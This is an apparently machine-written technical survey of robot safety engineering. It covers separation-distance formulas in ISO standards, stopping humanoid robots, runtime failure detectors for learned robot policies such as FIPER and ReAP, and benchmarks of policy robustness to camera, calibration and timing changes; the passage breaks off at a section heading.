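Engineers can easily leave out part of the reaction time. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the formula with a controller reaction time of 0.08 s, although its perception system supplies ten measurements a second. A person could move for 0.1 s before the next measurement arrives. At the paper's assumed speeds of 0.8 m/s for the person and 0.3 m/s for the robot, the gap between them could shrink by 11 cm in that time alone.

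### A monitor outside the plan

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies two factory cells where a laser scanner monitors two areas around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while the outer area, the warning field, is empty. When someone enters the warning field, the robot slows in proportion to how close they are, and it stops if they reach the inner area, the protective field.

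A planner's margin changes the path the robot plans, while the monitor only limits the robot's speed or stops it, even if the planner has calculated a safe way around the person. Because the monitor has no path or task and does not need to recognise objects, engineers can check and certify it separately, and the planner can be as complicated as they like. A learned monitor would be much harder to check and certify because its behaviour depends on its training data.

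Certification uses the performance levels in the standard ISO 13849-1, which run from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Collaborative robot applications commonly aim for level d, which requires a probability below one in a million per hour, or on average less than one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation. The level also requires design measures such as detecting faults and preventing one fault from disabling several parts at once.

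A performance level describes how reliably the monitor works, not whether the distance is right. If an engineer enters a stopping time of 0.3 s but the robot needs 0.5 s with a heavy load, even a perfectly reliable monitor will stop the robot too late whenever it carries that load.

The stop can take three forms. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the robot under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on, so the robot can resume quickly when the person leaves. Until then, a safety function checks that the robot stays still.

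### Early tests and the revised standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested a draft of the formula before ISO/TS 15066 appeared. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of people in the robot's workspace. The system combined these measurements with the position and velocity reported by the robot, calculated the required distance, and sent the robot a stop or restart command. The scanners tracked anything that moved, so a trolley could also stop the robot.

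The meaning of C still varies between sources. Bajrami and colleagues use it for both the scanner's measurement error and the reach of an undetected body part, which are separate terms in the six-term formula. In other work, C is the smallest distance allowed between person and robot. An engineer who copies a value of C from one source into another's formula may count the sensor error twice or leave it out.

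A companion standard, ISO 13855, covers where to place sensors and other safeguards around machines in general. Its 2010 edition calculated the distance as

S = K × T + C

where K is the person's speed and T the total time until the machine is safe. The formula had no separate term for measurement errors. The new edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaces C with two terms:

S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

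D<sub>DS</sub> is how far someone can reach over, under or through the detection zone. Z covers the other allowances, including those for errors in the positions of the person and the machine, false readings caused by reflectors, and brakes that weaken over time on moving machinery. The edition also adds distances for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. Under its definition of speed and separation control, a machine can keep its distance by changing its path as well as its speed.

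Germany's statutory accident insurers worked through the new rules for a 3D camera mounted above a robot, in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026). They assumed a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a response time of 0.3 s and a position error of 5 cm. The result depends heavily on the smallest object the camera can reliably detect:

| Smallest detectable object | Reach before detection | Required distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
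| 55 mm | 388 mm (forearm and hand) | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1,580 mm |

A camera that can detect 55 mm objects will detect an arm by the time the elbow enters the zone, while one that can't detect anything smaller than 70 mm may miss the arm altogether. Improving the detection limit from 70 mm to 55 mm shortens the separation distance by 477 mm, almost as much as cutting the response time from 0.3 s to zero. Improving the limit from 200 mm to 70 mm shortens the distance by only 130 mm.

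ISO 10218-2 came out three months after the revised ISO 13855 but cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date. For dated references, only the cited edition applies, so the revised rules do not automatically become requirements of ISO 10218-2.

### Letting the distance vary

All these calculations use fixed allowances, although conditions change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) starts from a required distance of 1.90 m. It then adds 60 ms to the reaction time, reduces the braking deceleration from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s² and adds 10 cm of sensing error, which together raise the required distance to 2.86 m. Weaker braking accounts for 70 cm of the increase, mostly because the person can walk further while the robot is stopping. A monitor that adjusts only for sensor quality would miss most of the increase.

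Other researchers try to make the distance smaller when the sensors are reliable. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, estimate the positions of 13 of a person's joints from camera images and predict how the joints will move over the next 0.4 s. They place a sphere around each predicted joint, and its size depends on the estimated uncertainty and on a factor set by conformal prediction. If the camera has a poor view of an arm, the spheres around it grow. The robot carries out its next movement only if it could still stop afterwards without touching any region the person might reach.

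The predicted regions had a median volume of 0.090 m³, compared with 0.686 m³ when the software assumed that every body part could move at 2 m/s in any direction. To estimate how often relying on the smaller regions would be dangerous, Thumm and colleagues placed recorded movements at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times. In four cases, the person touched the robot during a movement that the software had approved. This gave an upper bound of 9.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures per hour, just below the limit for level d. The 2 m/s assumption led to no such failures and a bound about six times lower.

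This bound applies to a person who is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. At ten times that exposure, the bound would be roughly ten times higher and well over the limit. All the test movements came from one person, and the researchers removed those faster than 2 m/s. The system also has no backup hardware, so it could not reach level d on its own even with a lower failure rate. The checks for unfamiliar images and movements take about 45 ms of the system's 66 ms processing time, which adds 12 cm to the required separation at the walking and robot speeds from the first example. Thumm and colleagues do not report whether the smaller regions made the robot more productive.

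Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, do measure productivity. A standard monitor assumes that a person keeps walking at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's measured acceleration, predicts the smallest distance that would occur if the robot braked now, and lets the robot slow down or move slightly aside. They compared three controllers in about four hours of simulated pick-and-place work with recorded human movements:

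| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard monitor | 41 | 100% |
| Prediction, with limited detours | 789 | 93% |
| Prediction, with unlimited detours | 994 | 63% |

Prediction alone cannot explain so large a gain, because the standard monitor could not leave the planned path. The controllers also differed in safety. In a test on a real arm, the version with limited detours sometimes kept moving towards a person after the predicted distance had fallen below the minimum, because the arm could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C to allow for this, which would probably reduce the number of extra laps. Their test contradicts their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety.

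Bajrami and colleagues leave the certified monitor in control and change only the size of its protective field. A larger field lets the robot move faster or brake more gently, but people walking past trigger more stops. Their camera recorded where people went over several shifts, and software replayed the recordings to count how many stops each possible field would have caused. The software then recommended the field that would have lost the least time.

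In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. Because of confidentiality agreements, the researchers published only summary results, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gain came from the new fields. An earlier method achieved a much larger gain, cutting task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed ISO/TS 15066 distances, but it adjusted its zones continuously and assumed ideal perception.

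A safety engineer reviews every recommendation and the laser scanner still stops the robot, so an error in the camera's estimate of someone's position cannot make the cell unsafe. The two companies allowed the installation only on this condition. Bajrami and colleagues found no other companies willing to take part, partly because changing an approved safety system requires a new risk assessment.

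### People the formula does not protect

The allowance Z<sub>d</sub> covers errors in the position of a person the sensor has detected, but not the possibility that someone is hidden behind a pallet. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, therefore added a function to NIST's system that tracks areas the scanners cannot see. A monitor can treat such an area as occupied, but then every large workpiece may slow the robot.

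Someone may also get in under the sensor's detection zone. A 3D zone has to end above the floor, because measurement errors would otherwise make the floor register as an intruder. According to DGUV, a gap of more than 200 mm always leaves a risk that someone crawls underneath.

The formula also assumes a maximum walking speed. ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. In the first example, someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s before the robot stops, while the robot moves 0.25 m towards them. The person and the robot would collide before the robot stopped, even if the sensors had measured every position perfectly.

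Workers can also deliberately defeat the monitor. In studies by the German insurers, some people kept extra distance from the detection zone, while others took the most efficient route and were willing to enter the zone when the stops delayed them only a little. The insurers warn that badly shaped zones give people a reason to bypass the system. An overly large margin can therefore reduce safety if it leads someone to switch the monitor off.

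### Stopping a humanoid safely

Everything so far assumes that a stopped robot is safe. An arm bolted to the floor usually is, because its brakes hold its joints when the power goes off. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors, can make it fall. If the robot is 1.7 m tall, it can hit someone about 1.7 m from its feet, beyond the 1.21 m separation distance in the first example.

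A category 1 stop works if the robot reaches a stable posture before the power goes off. A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing, but its joints must keep moving slightly, and people nearby depend on the balance software for their safety.

ISO 10218-2 does not cover the mobility hazards of robots mounted on mobile platforms, and it offers little help with robots that can fall over. In 2025, ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

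In September 2026, Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a humanoid robot that uses cameras and other sensors to look for people. Depending on the situation, it moves out of the way, stands still or lowers itself to the ground (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). A kneeling robot is less likely to topple and has less far to fall. The evidence so far consists of company statements and a promotional video, which do not show how often the robot detects people in time.

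Kneeling also takes time, which counts as stopping time in the formula. If it takes 2 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before the robot is down. In the video, the robot kneels when someone comes round a corner, where a person may be much closer than 3.2 m when they first become visible.

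## A failure detector for learned robot policies

Separation monitoring keeps people away from a moving robot, but it does not detect when the robot is about to drop a cup. A robot with a task planner can catch some of these problems by checking each action's preconditions against an explicit state estimate, but a learned policy has neither. It outputs a movement for any camera image, even one unlike anything in its training data.

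It is also difficult to prove in advance that the policy is safe. Formal verification usually checks a system against statements about its state, such as "the room is occupied". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that neural networks are hard to interpret and often fail in unfamiliar settings.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that looks for two warning signs: unfamiliar observations and disagreement among the movements the policy might make next. In tests on five tasks, it flagged 92% of failed runs on average, but also 35% of successful ones.

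### Sentinel's two checks

FIPER monitors generative policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of actions called an action chunk. Running such a policy several times on the same image gives different chunks. The robot carries out the first part of one chunk, then takes a new image and generates another chunk. In one FIPER task, folding a rope into a pretzel, each chunk has 16 actions and the robot executes the first eight.

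Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced an earlier monitor, Sentinel, in 2024. It uses the overlap between consecutive chunks, where the last eight actions of the old chunk cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. Sentinel's consistency check, STAC, samples many chunks each time and measures how much the two sets differ over that period. Large differences suggest that the policy is behaving erratically.

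A policy can also fail smoothly, for example by wiping steadily beside the stain. Sentinel adds a vision-language model, which is used to assess from camera images whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) assigns erratic failures to the first check and failures to make progress to the second.

The consistency check can mislead when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a box stands between the gripper and a cup, and the demonstrations pass it on both sides. At first, half of the sampled chunks go left and half go right. Once the gripper has moved left, they all go left, so the samples have changed sharply although nothing is wrong.

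### How FIPER scores images and actions

FIPER's observation score is the distance between the outputs of two neural networks. Both receive the policy's own compressed description of its observation, which already leaves out much of the visual detail that is irrelevant to the task, such as changes in the background. The first network has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to match the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The outputs nearly match on similar observations and usually differ more on unfamiliar ones.

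For the action score, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 chunks from the same observation. It divides space into cells and, for each future moment in the chunk, calculates the share p<sub>c</sub> of sampled gripper positions that fall in cell c. The entropy

E = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>c</sub>

measures how scattered the positions are, and the score is the sum of E over all moments in the chunk.

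Suppose 16 of 32 samples pass the box on the left, all in one cell, and the other 16 pass on the right, all in another. The entropy is 1 bit. If the samples are instead spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits. The variance could be the same in both cases, but only the second suggests that the policy has no clear course of action.

### Why FIPER waits for both warnings

Each score alone gives false alarms. A policy trained on small blocks may push a larger one without trouble, even though the larger block looks unfamiliar. Sampled actions can also vary widely during a successful run, for example because the demonstrators grasped a handle in many slightly different ways.

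Each score can also miss failures. If the policy mistakes a new object for its target, all 32 samples may show the same wrong movement, so the entropy stays low. If the gripper closes a few millimetres beside a familiar handle, the image may look normal.

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one odd image or a brief hesitation has little effect. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm when either total was too high caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. Requiring both caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs.

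The drawback is that FIPER misses failures that only one score detects, and it may warn later. In the pretzel task, some ropes had an unusual twist that made them spring back after the robot laid them down. Across all failures in this task, the action score alone raised an alarm after an average of 13% of the time limit. The combined rule raised one after 33%, about 14 policy steps later out of the 70 allowed.

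### What thresholds from successful runs guarantee

Römer and colleagues set the thresholds from 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one, without recording any failures, which can be dangerous to produce. In the simplest version with a guarantee, conformal prediction uses the highest score from each successful run to set a threshold that at most a chosen share δ of new successful runs will ever exceed. An alarm requires both scores to exceed their thresholds, so the combined rule is no more likely to raise a false alarm than either score alone.

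This limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection, because the calculation uses no information about failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit.

FIPER's best results lack even this guarantee. They came from setting a separate threshold for each moment, which limits false alarms at that moment but not over a whole run. The target false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10%, far below the actual rate of 35%. With thresholds designed for whole runs, 13–16% of successful runs triggered an alarm, but the detection rate fell to 59–72%.

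Even those false-alarm rates exceeded the targets, partly because the test scenes differed from the calibration scenes. The researchers also used the same runs to train the observation score and set its threshold, which can make the threshold too low. With ten successful runs, the conformal rule gives a finite threshold only for false-alarm targets of at least 1/11, or about 9%.

### Tests on five tasks

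The test runs included changes meant to cause more failures, such as different block sizes, target positions or starting positions. About a third to two-thirds of the runs in each task failed. Two of the policies used flow matching and three used diffusion, both of which generate actions from noise.

| Task | Policy | Test runs | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average alarm time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
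| Push two blocks into matching boxes (simulated) | Flow matching | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Place a block on a target (simulated) | Flow matching | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Push a T-shaped object into position (simulated) | Diffusion | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | Diffusion | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Push a chair under a table (real) | Diffusion | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

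The alarm time is a share of the maximum run length and covers only detected failures.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing gives 50%. FIPER reached 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four older methods and 68% for STAC. The researchers left Sentinel's vision-language model out of the comparison because they considered it too slow to predict failures early.

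The action score alone reached 74%. Adding the observation score hardly changed the results in the three simulated tasks. About three-quarters of the average reduction in false alarms came from the chair task, which had only 20 test runs, so the evidence for combining the scores is weaker than it appears from the averages.

The researchers also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its performance across these same tasks, which probably makes the results somewhat optimistic. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 policy steps long, but a chair run lasts at most 22 steps, so a window meant to cover only recent steps always covers the entire run.

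### When failures are rare

A working robot should fail much less often than the robots in these tests. Suppose 1% of episodes fail, and a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. In 10,000 episodes, 100 fail and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 successes. Of its 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%.

In general, if a share π of episodes fail, the detector catches a share d of failures and flags a share f of successes, the probability that an alarm is right is

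πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

On average, FIPER flags 92% of failed episodes and 35% of successful ones. At these rates, an alarm has a 72% chance of being correct if half of all episodes fail, but only a 2.6% chance if 1% fail. At a 1% failure rate, a robot that runs 1,000 episodes a day would produce about nine correct alarms and 347 false ones. For half of the alarms to be correct at that failure rate, a detector that catches 90% of failures could flag no more than about 0.9% of successes.

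This makes balanced accuracy a poor guide to how well a detector would work in daily use. A detector that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successes has a balanced accuracy of about 80%, close to FIPER's 78%, but 38% of its alarms would be correct.

### Detectors under changed conditions

A trained detector can become less reliable in new surroundings. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an existing detector, SAFE, in which a small network estimates the risk of failure from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. Unlike FIPER, SAFE learns from both failed and successful runs.

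SAFECAST trains the network and sets its thresholds on data that also includes runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table or reworded instructions. The robot repeats the task under each change because its movements may differ. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
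| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped with all four policies. But on the real robot with π0, a rule that always predicts failure scored higher than either detector. That rule scores well only because about 58% of the test runs failed, and it is useless in practice because it would stop every run. Still, both detectors must have missed most failures at the strictest setting in the main comparison, which is meant to keep false alarms near 10%. SAFE scored 0.17 at that setting and SAFECAST scored 0.30, which is low given how many runs failed.

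Training on a larger mix of changes that included new lighting and table textures generally worked less well than training with only extra objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee, and that the detector may still fail under changes not represented in the added runs.

### Predicting the result of a proposed action

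FIPER and SAFE estimate risk from the current observation or the policy's own signals. But a scene can look normal even when the robot's next movement will knock over a cup, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the proposed actions will do.

ReAP first trains a detector on images from successful and failed runs. The detector compresses each image into a short list of numbers and converts them into a risk score. A second network uses the current numbers and the robot's proposed actions to predict the numbers after those actions, usually ten control steps later. The detector then computes a risk score from the predicted numbers. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. This catches more failures than requiring both to be high, but if each check has a false-alarm limit of 5%, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 10%.

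The next table compares ReAP with FIPER on four learned policies in simulation. Here a missed failure counts as an alarm at 100% of the run.

| Policy | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, ReAP | Alarm time, FIPER | Alarm time, ReAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 80.8% | 77.0% | 81% | 33% |
| π0 | 86.6% | 86.5% | 52% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 81.5% | 78.5% | 49% | 31% |
| Fast-WAM | 59.7% | 77.9% | 59% | 59% |

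With the first three policies, ReAP's advantage is earlier warning rather than accuracy. It also needs recorded failures for training, which FIPER does not.

Prediction accounts for only part of ReAP's performance. In one set of 150 OpenVLA runs, the image detector alone caught 45 of 75 failures and gave 14 false alarms. Adding the predictor raised the failures caught to 62 and the false alarms to 21. With π0, adding the predictor raised the failures caught from 47 to 51 of 60 and gave one more false alarm.

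The predictor uses the proposed actions. When the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. But with OpenVLA it predicts only one control step ahead, and the scene hardly changes in that time. Its gain there may come mostly from recognising suspicious actions, such as an excessive turn of the gripper, rather than from predicting their results.

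Changed conditions are a problem for ReAP too. On three tasks absent from its training data, its balanced accuracy was 68%, even though the thresholds came from successful runs of those tasks. FIPER scored 60% on the same tasks.

### Whether the alarm leaves time to act

An alarm 30% of the way through a run is early only if the failure has not already happened. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began in the OpenVLA and π0 runs. For the failures ReAP detected, its alarms came before that moment by an average of 8% of the run with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. FIPER's alarms came after it, by 49% and 18%. OpenVLA normally gives the same action for the same input, so the researchers had to add randomness to create samples for FIPER, which may have put FIPER at a disadvantage.

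A failed run lasted 535 steps. At 20 steps a second, ReAP's average lead would be about 2.2 seconds with OpenVLA and 1.2 seconds with π0. This is rough evidence, because the model's estimates are approximate and many alarms can be late even when the average lead is positive. A failure may also start well before the last moment when the robot could still recover.

Processing uses up some of the warning time. On the researchers' hardware, generating and checking actions took 225 milliseconds with FIPER and 81 with ReAP's predictor. In that time, a gripper moving at 20 cm/s travels 4.5 cm and 1.6 cm, respectively. FIPER also checks only when the policy generates a new chunk of actions. If the robot executes eight actions from each chunk at ten per second, a problem can go unchecked for 0.8 seconds. ReAP's image detector takes about 10 milliseconds and runs without waiting for the policy.

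One or two seconds of warning is usually enough to stop a slow arm automatically. Stopping prevents further damage but does not finish the task. The robot can retry, but the same policy may make the same mistake in the same unfamiliar scene, so it may help to move the arm back to a familiar position first. Replanning requires a separate planner or another way to choose actions. ReAP's predictor scores each chunk before the robot executes it, so the robot could in principle reject a risky chunk and have the policy generate another.

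Asking a person for help works best if the robot stops first, since one or two seconds is little time to look up and understand the scene. Each false alarm then wastes working time. If 15% of alarms are right and a needless stop takes one minute, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if each failure it prevents would have been worse than losing about 5.5 minutes of work. At FIPER's 2.6%, the figure is about 38 minutes. A parcel misplaced by a warehouse robot may not be that serious, but a failure during robot-assisted surgery easily could be.

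None of the tests of FIPER, SAFECAST or ReAP measured how often a fallback prevented a failure. In ReAP's real-robot trials of folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes, the software recorded the alarms while the robot carried on. In a direct test, the robot would respond to a random half of its alarms and ignore the rest. Researchers would then compare the number of tasks completed and objects damaged in each half.

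## A benchmark that changes the robot's cameras, calibration and timing

The tests of failure detectors mostly changed the objects, the instructions or the starting positions. The robot can also change, for example when someone bumps a camera, the calibration drifts or a new controller runs at a different rate. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often nine learned policies succeed in simulation when the robot changes in these ways but the tasks stay the same. The average success rate was 93.2% on the unchanged robot, 76.7% at the middle of five severity levels and 50.9% at the highest.

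### Earlier tests on the same tasks

LIBERO is a standard set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It has three groups of ten short tasks, called Spatial, Object and Goal, and one group of ten longer tasks. By 2025, the best VLAs completed the task in more than 95% of their runs.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven aspects of these tasks, including the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instructions. Some of the ten models they tested failed at most tasks after a single kind of change:

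| Model | Unchanged | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose | Lighting | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |

The models had apparently memorised where things were. Extra objects on the table did little harm to several of them, but their success dropped sharply when the target object was in a new place. When the instruction named a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often fetched the original object. A wrist camera helped, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one completed only 16.8% of the tasks with a changed viewpoint.

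Newer models do better, even when they train only on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT scores about 70% over all LIBERO-Plus variants. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.4% for a policy that takes up to a minute of video as input. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% for a version of the model ABot-M0. That model was still weakest on changed starting poses (61%) and viewpoints (66%), compared with about 95% for lighting. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.1% on a 15% sample of the variants, for a policy that also learned to predict features of future camera images during training.

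A high LIBERO-Plus score is little evidence that a robot would handle most hardware faults well. The benchmark's "sensor noise" affects only the images, and no variant changes the calibration, the strength of the motor response or the control rate.

### Eleven changes to the robot

LIBERO-RIG covers these faults. The table shows its 11 types of change and the average success at the middle severity.

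| What changes | Middle severity | Highest severity | Success at middle severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the scene camera | 20° around the table, 1.2 times nearer or farther | 50°, 1.6 times | 44.8% |
| Direction of the scene camera | 10° | 25° | 59.6% |
| Position of the robot's base | 5 cm and 10° | 15 cm and 25° | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration (rotates every commanded movement) | 10° | 25° | 75.2% |
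| Scene camera's field of view | 8° wider or narrower | 18° | 77.7% |
| Control rate, normally 20 Hz | 50 Hz | 100 Hz | 78.6% |
| Table height | 4 cm | 10 cm | 84.6% |
| Size of the gripper pads | 15% | 25% | 84.6% |
| Mounting of the wrist camera | 4° and 1 cm | 15° and 3 cm | 89.0% |
| Strength of each movement | 20% too strong or weak | 50% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the arm pose reported to the policy | 1 cm and 2° | 5 cm and 8° | 93.1% |

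Four of these faults leave the first camera image unchanged: wrong calibration, wrong movement strength, a wrong control rate and noise in the reported pose. The policy can detect them only from the arm's movement or the reported pose.

Changes in table height apply to only two of the four task groups, which leaves 210 combinations of task group, fault and severity. Cui and colleagues ran 500 episodes per model for each combination, using 50 starting arrangements for each of ten tasks. One model, LingBot-VA, can do only the longer tasks, so the averages cover the other eight models. The total, including unperturbed runs, is 881,500 episodes.

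The researchers chose the severity of each change and do not claim that these severities match the drift of real robots. The order of the rows therefore depends partly on those choices. A 20° camera shift and a 20% error in movement strength have no common scale, and a laboratory may see one far more often than the other.

### Checking that the tasks remain possible

A low score would mean little if the change made the task impossible. To check whether the calibration fault did this, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with commands corrected for the known rotation. These replays succeeded 93–107% as often as replays on the unchanged robot.

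To test whether the task was still possible after changes in control rate, base position and table height, Cui and colleagues used a scripted controller that follows a demonstrated path and checks the arm's true position at every step. It could not confirm this in 30 of 80 cases. But in 29 of those, at least one policy reached 30% or more of its normal success rate, and in the other, policies succeeded 20 times. The team kept all 30 cases in the score because dropping them would have raised the averages and removed some of the conditions that best separate the models.

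In 5% of the episodes with changed cameras, an object needed for the task was almost never visible to the moved camera. These episodes are included in the results, but they cannot explain the largest drops. At the second-highest camera shift, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 23% of the Goal tasks, although every object needed for the task was visible to the moved camera.

### Differences between models

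A model's success on the unchanged robot is a poor guide to its robustness. X-VLA had the highest score without faults, 97.6%, but its average score across all the faults, 71.0%, ranked sixth of eight. π0.5 ranked first on that average with 84.6%, and NORA ranked last with 55.0%.

Each model also has its own weak points. π0.5's success rate fell to about 19% when the wrist camera was at its most displaced. NORA doesn't use a wrist camera, so this fault had no effect on it, but it also lacked the protection a wrist camera gives when the scene camera moves, and it failed nearly every task at the larger shifts.

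Changing the control rate reduced success the most at the fourth severity level, where the rate drops from 20 to 5 Hz and average success was 15.3%. At 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17% of a commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to command much larger movements than they need. At 5 Hz, the arm completes about 64% of each movement and overshoots. In one replay, the same eight commands moved the gripper 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz.

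OpenVLA-OFT also executes eight commands before it uses a new image, which takes 0.4 s at 20 Hz but 1.6 s at 5 Hz. Giving it four times as long to finish the task raised its success rate only from 10% to 21% of normal. Letting it use a new image every 0.4 s raised its success rate to 80% of normal.

Delay was even more harmful in a pilot test, where carrying out commands 0.4 s late reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues left delay out of the final score because other software can compensate for it by waiting for the arm to stop before taking a new image. That works in LIBERO, where objects stay still, but not if someone is sliding the cup along the table.

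### Noise in the report and noise in the controller

Noise in the reported arm pose had almost no effect on most of the nine models, even though many policies receive this pose as an input. Three of the models do not use it, and most of the others barely respond to it. X-VLA relies on it more, and its success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7% at the highest noise level.

Cui and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial tasks. When they replaced the reported pose with random or frozen values, success stayed at its normal 97%. The policy can evidently locate the arm well enough from the camera images.

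They then added noise to the estimate that the controller itself uses to move the arm:

| Standard deviation of the position noise | Only in the report to the policy | In the controller's own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98% |
| 1 cm | 97.2% | 89% |
| 2 cm | 96.0% | 47% |

The arm still goes where the policy sends it when the noise is only in the reported pose, but the same noise in the controller's estimate moves the arm to the wrong place. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot would usually affect both, so the 93.1% for pose noise in the table of faults understates the danger. The controller test used one model and 100 episodes per noise level. Its noise was random, so it does not show how much harm a constant offset would do.

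### Why training on altered images did not help with calibration

OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT, but Fei and colleagues trained it further on the kinds of changes in LIBERO-Plus. It did better when the scene camera changed and no better otherwise:

| Fault, averaged over all severities | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the scene camera | 59.0% | 78.7% |
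| Direction of the scene camera | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Mounting of the wrist camera | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Control rate | 66.1% | 65.3% |

Training on altered images teaches a policy to choose the right movement even when the scene looks different. With a calibration fault, the scene looks normal but the usual command is wrong. To compensate, the policy would have to compare the movement it requested with the movement the robot made. According to Yin and colleagues, most VLAs use a single image or less than a second of observations, which gives them little basis for that comparison.

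A pilot study gave a similar result. Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. This improved its scores under camera changes on the Spatial and Object tasks but did not help with faults that leave the images unchanged. Its success on the ordinary longer tasks fell to 69%.

X-VLA was the only model that calibration faults hardly affected, with 96.8% success. Most VLAs output relative movements, such as "20 cm forward", while X-VLA outputs an absolute target position. Suppose a calibration error turns every movement by 10°. A relative movement of 20 cm then ends 3.5 cm from the intended point, and the next command starts from there. With an absolute target, the controller measures the remaining 3.5 cm and moves again. That movement is also 10° off, but it ends 0.6 cm from the target. The error therefore shrinks even when X-VLA carries out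 30 steps without a new image.

This explanation is plausible but rests on one model, which also differs from the others in its training data. It also depends on how the benchmark simulates the fault. LIBERO-RIG turns the direction of movement but leaves the target where the policy put it, while a real calibration error may shift the target as well. A 10° rotation around the robot's base would move a target 50 cm from the base by almost 9 cm, and the controller would steer the arm accurately to the wrong place.

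### A conflicting result

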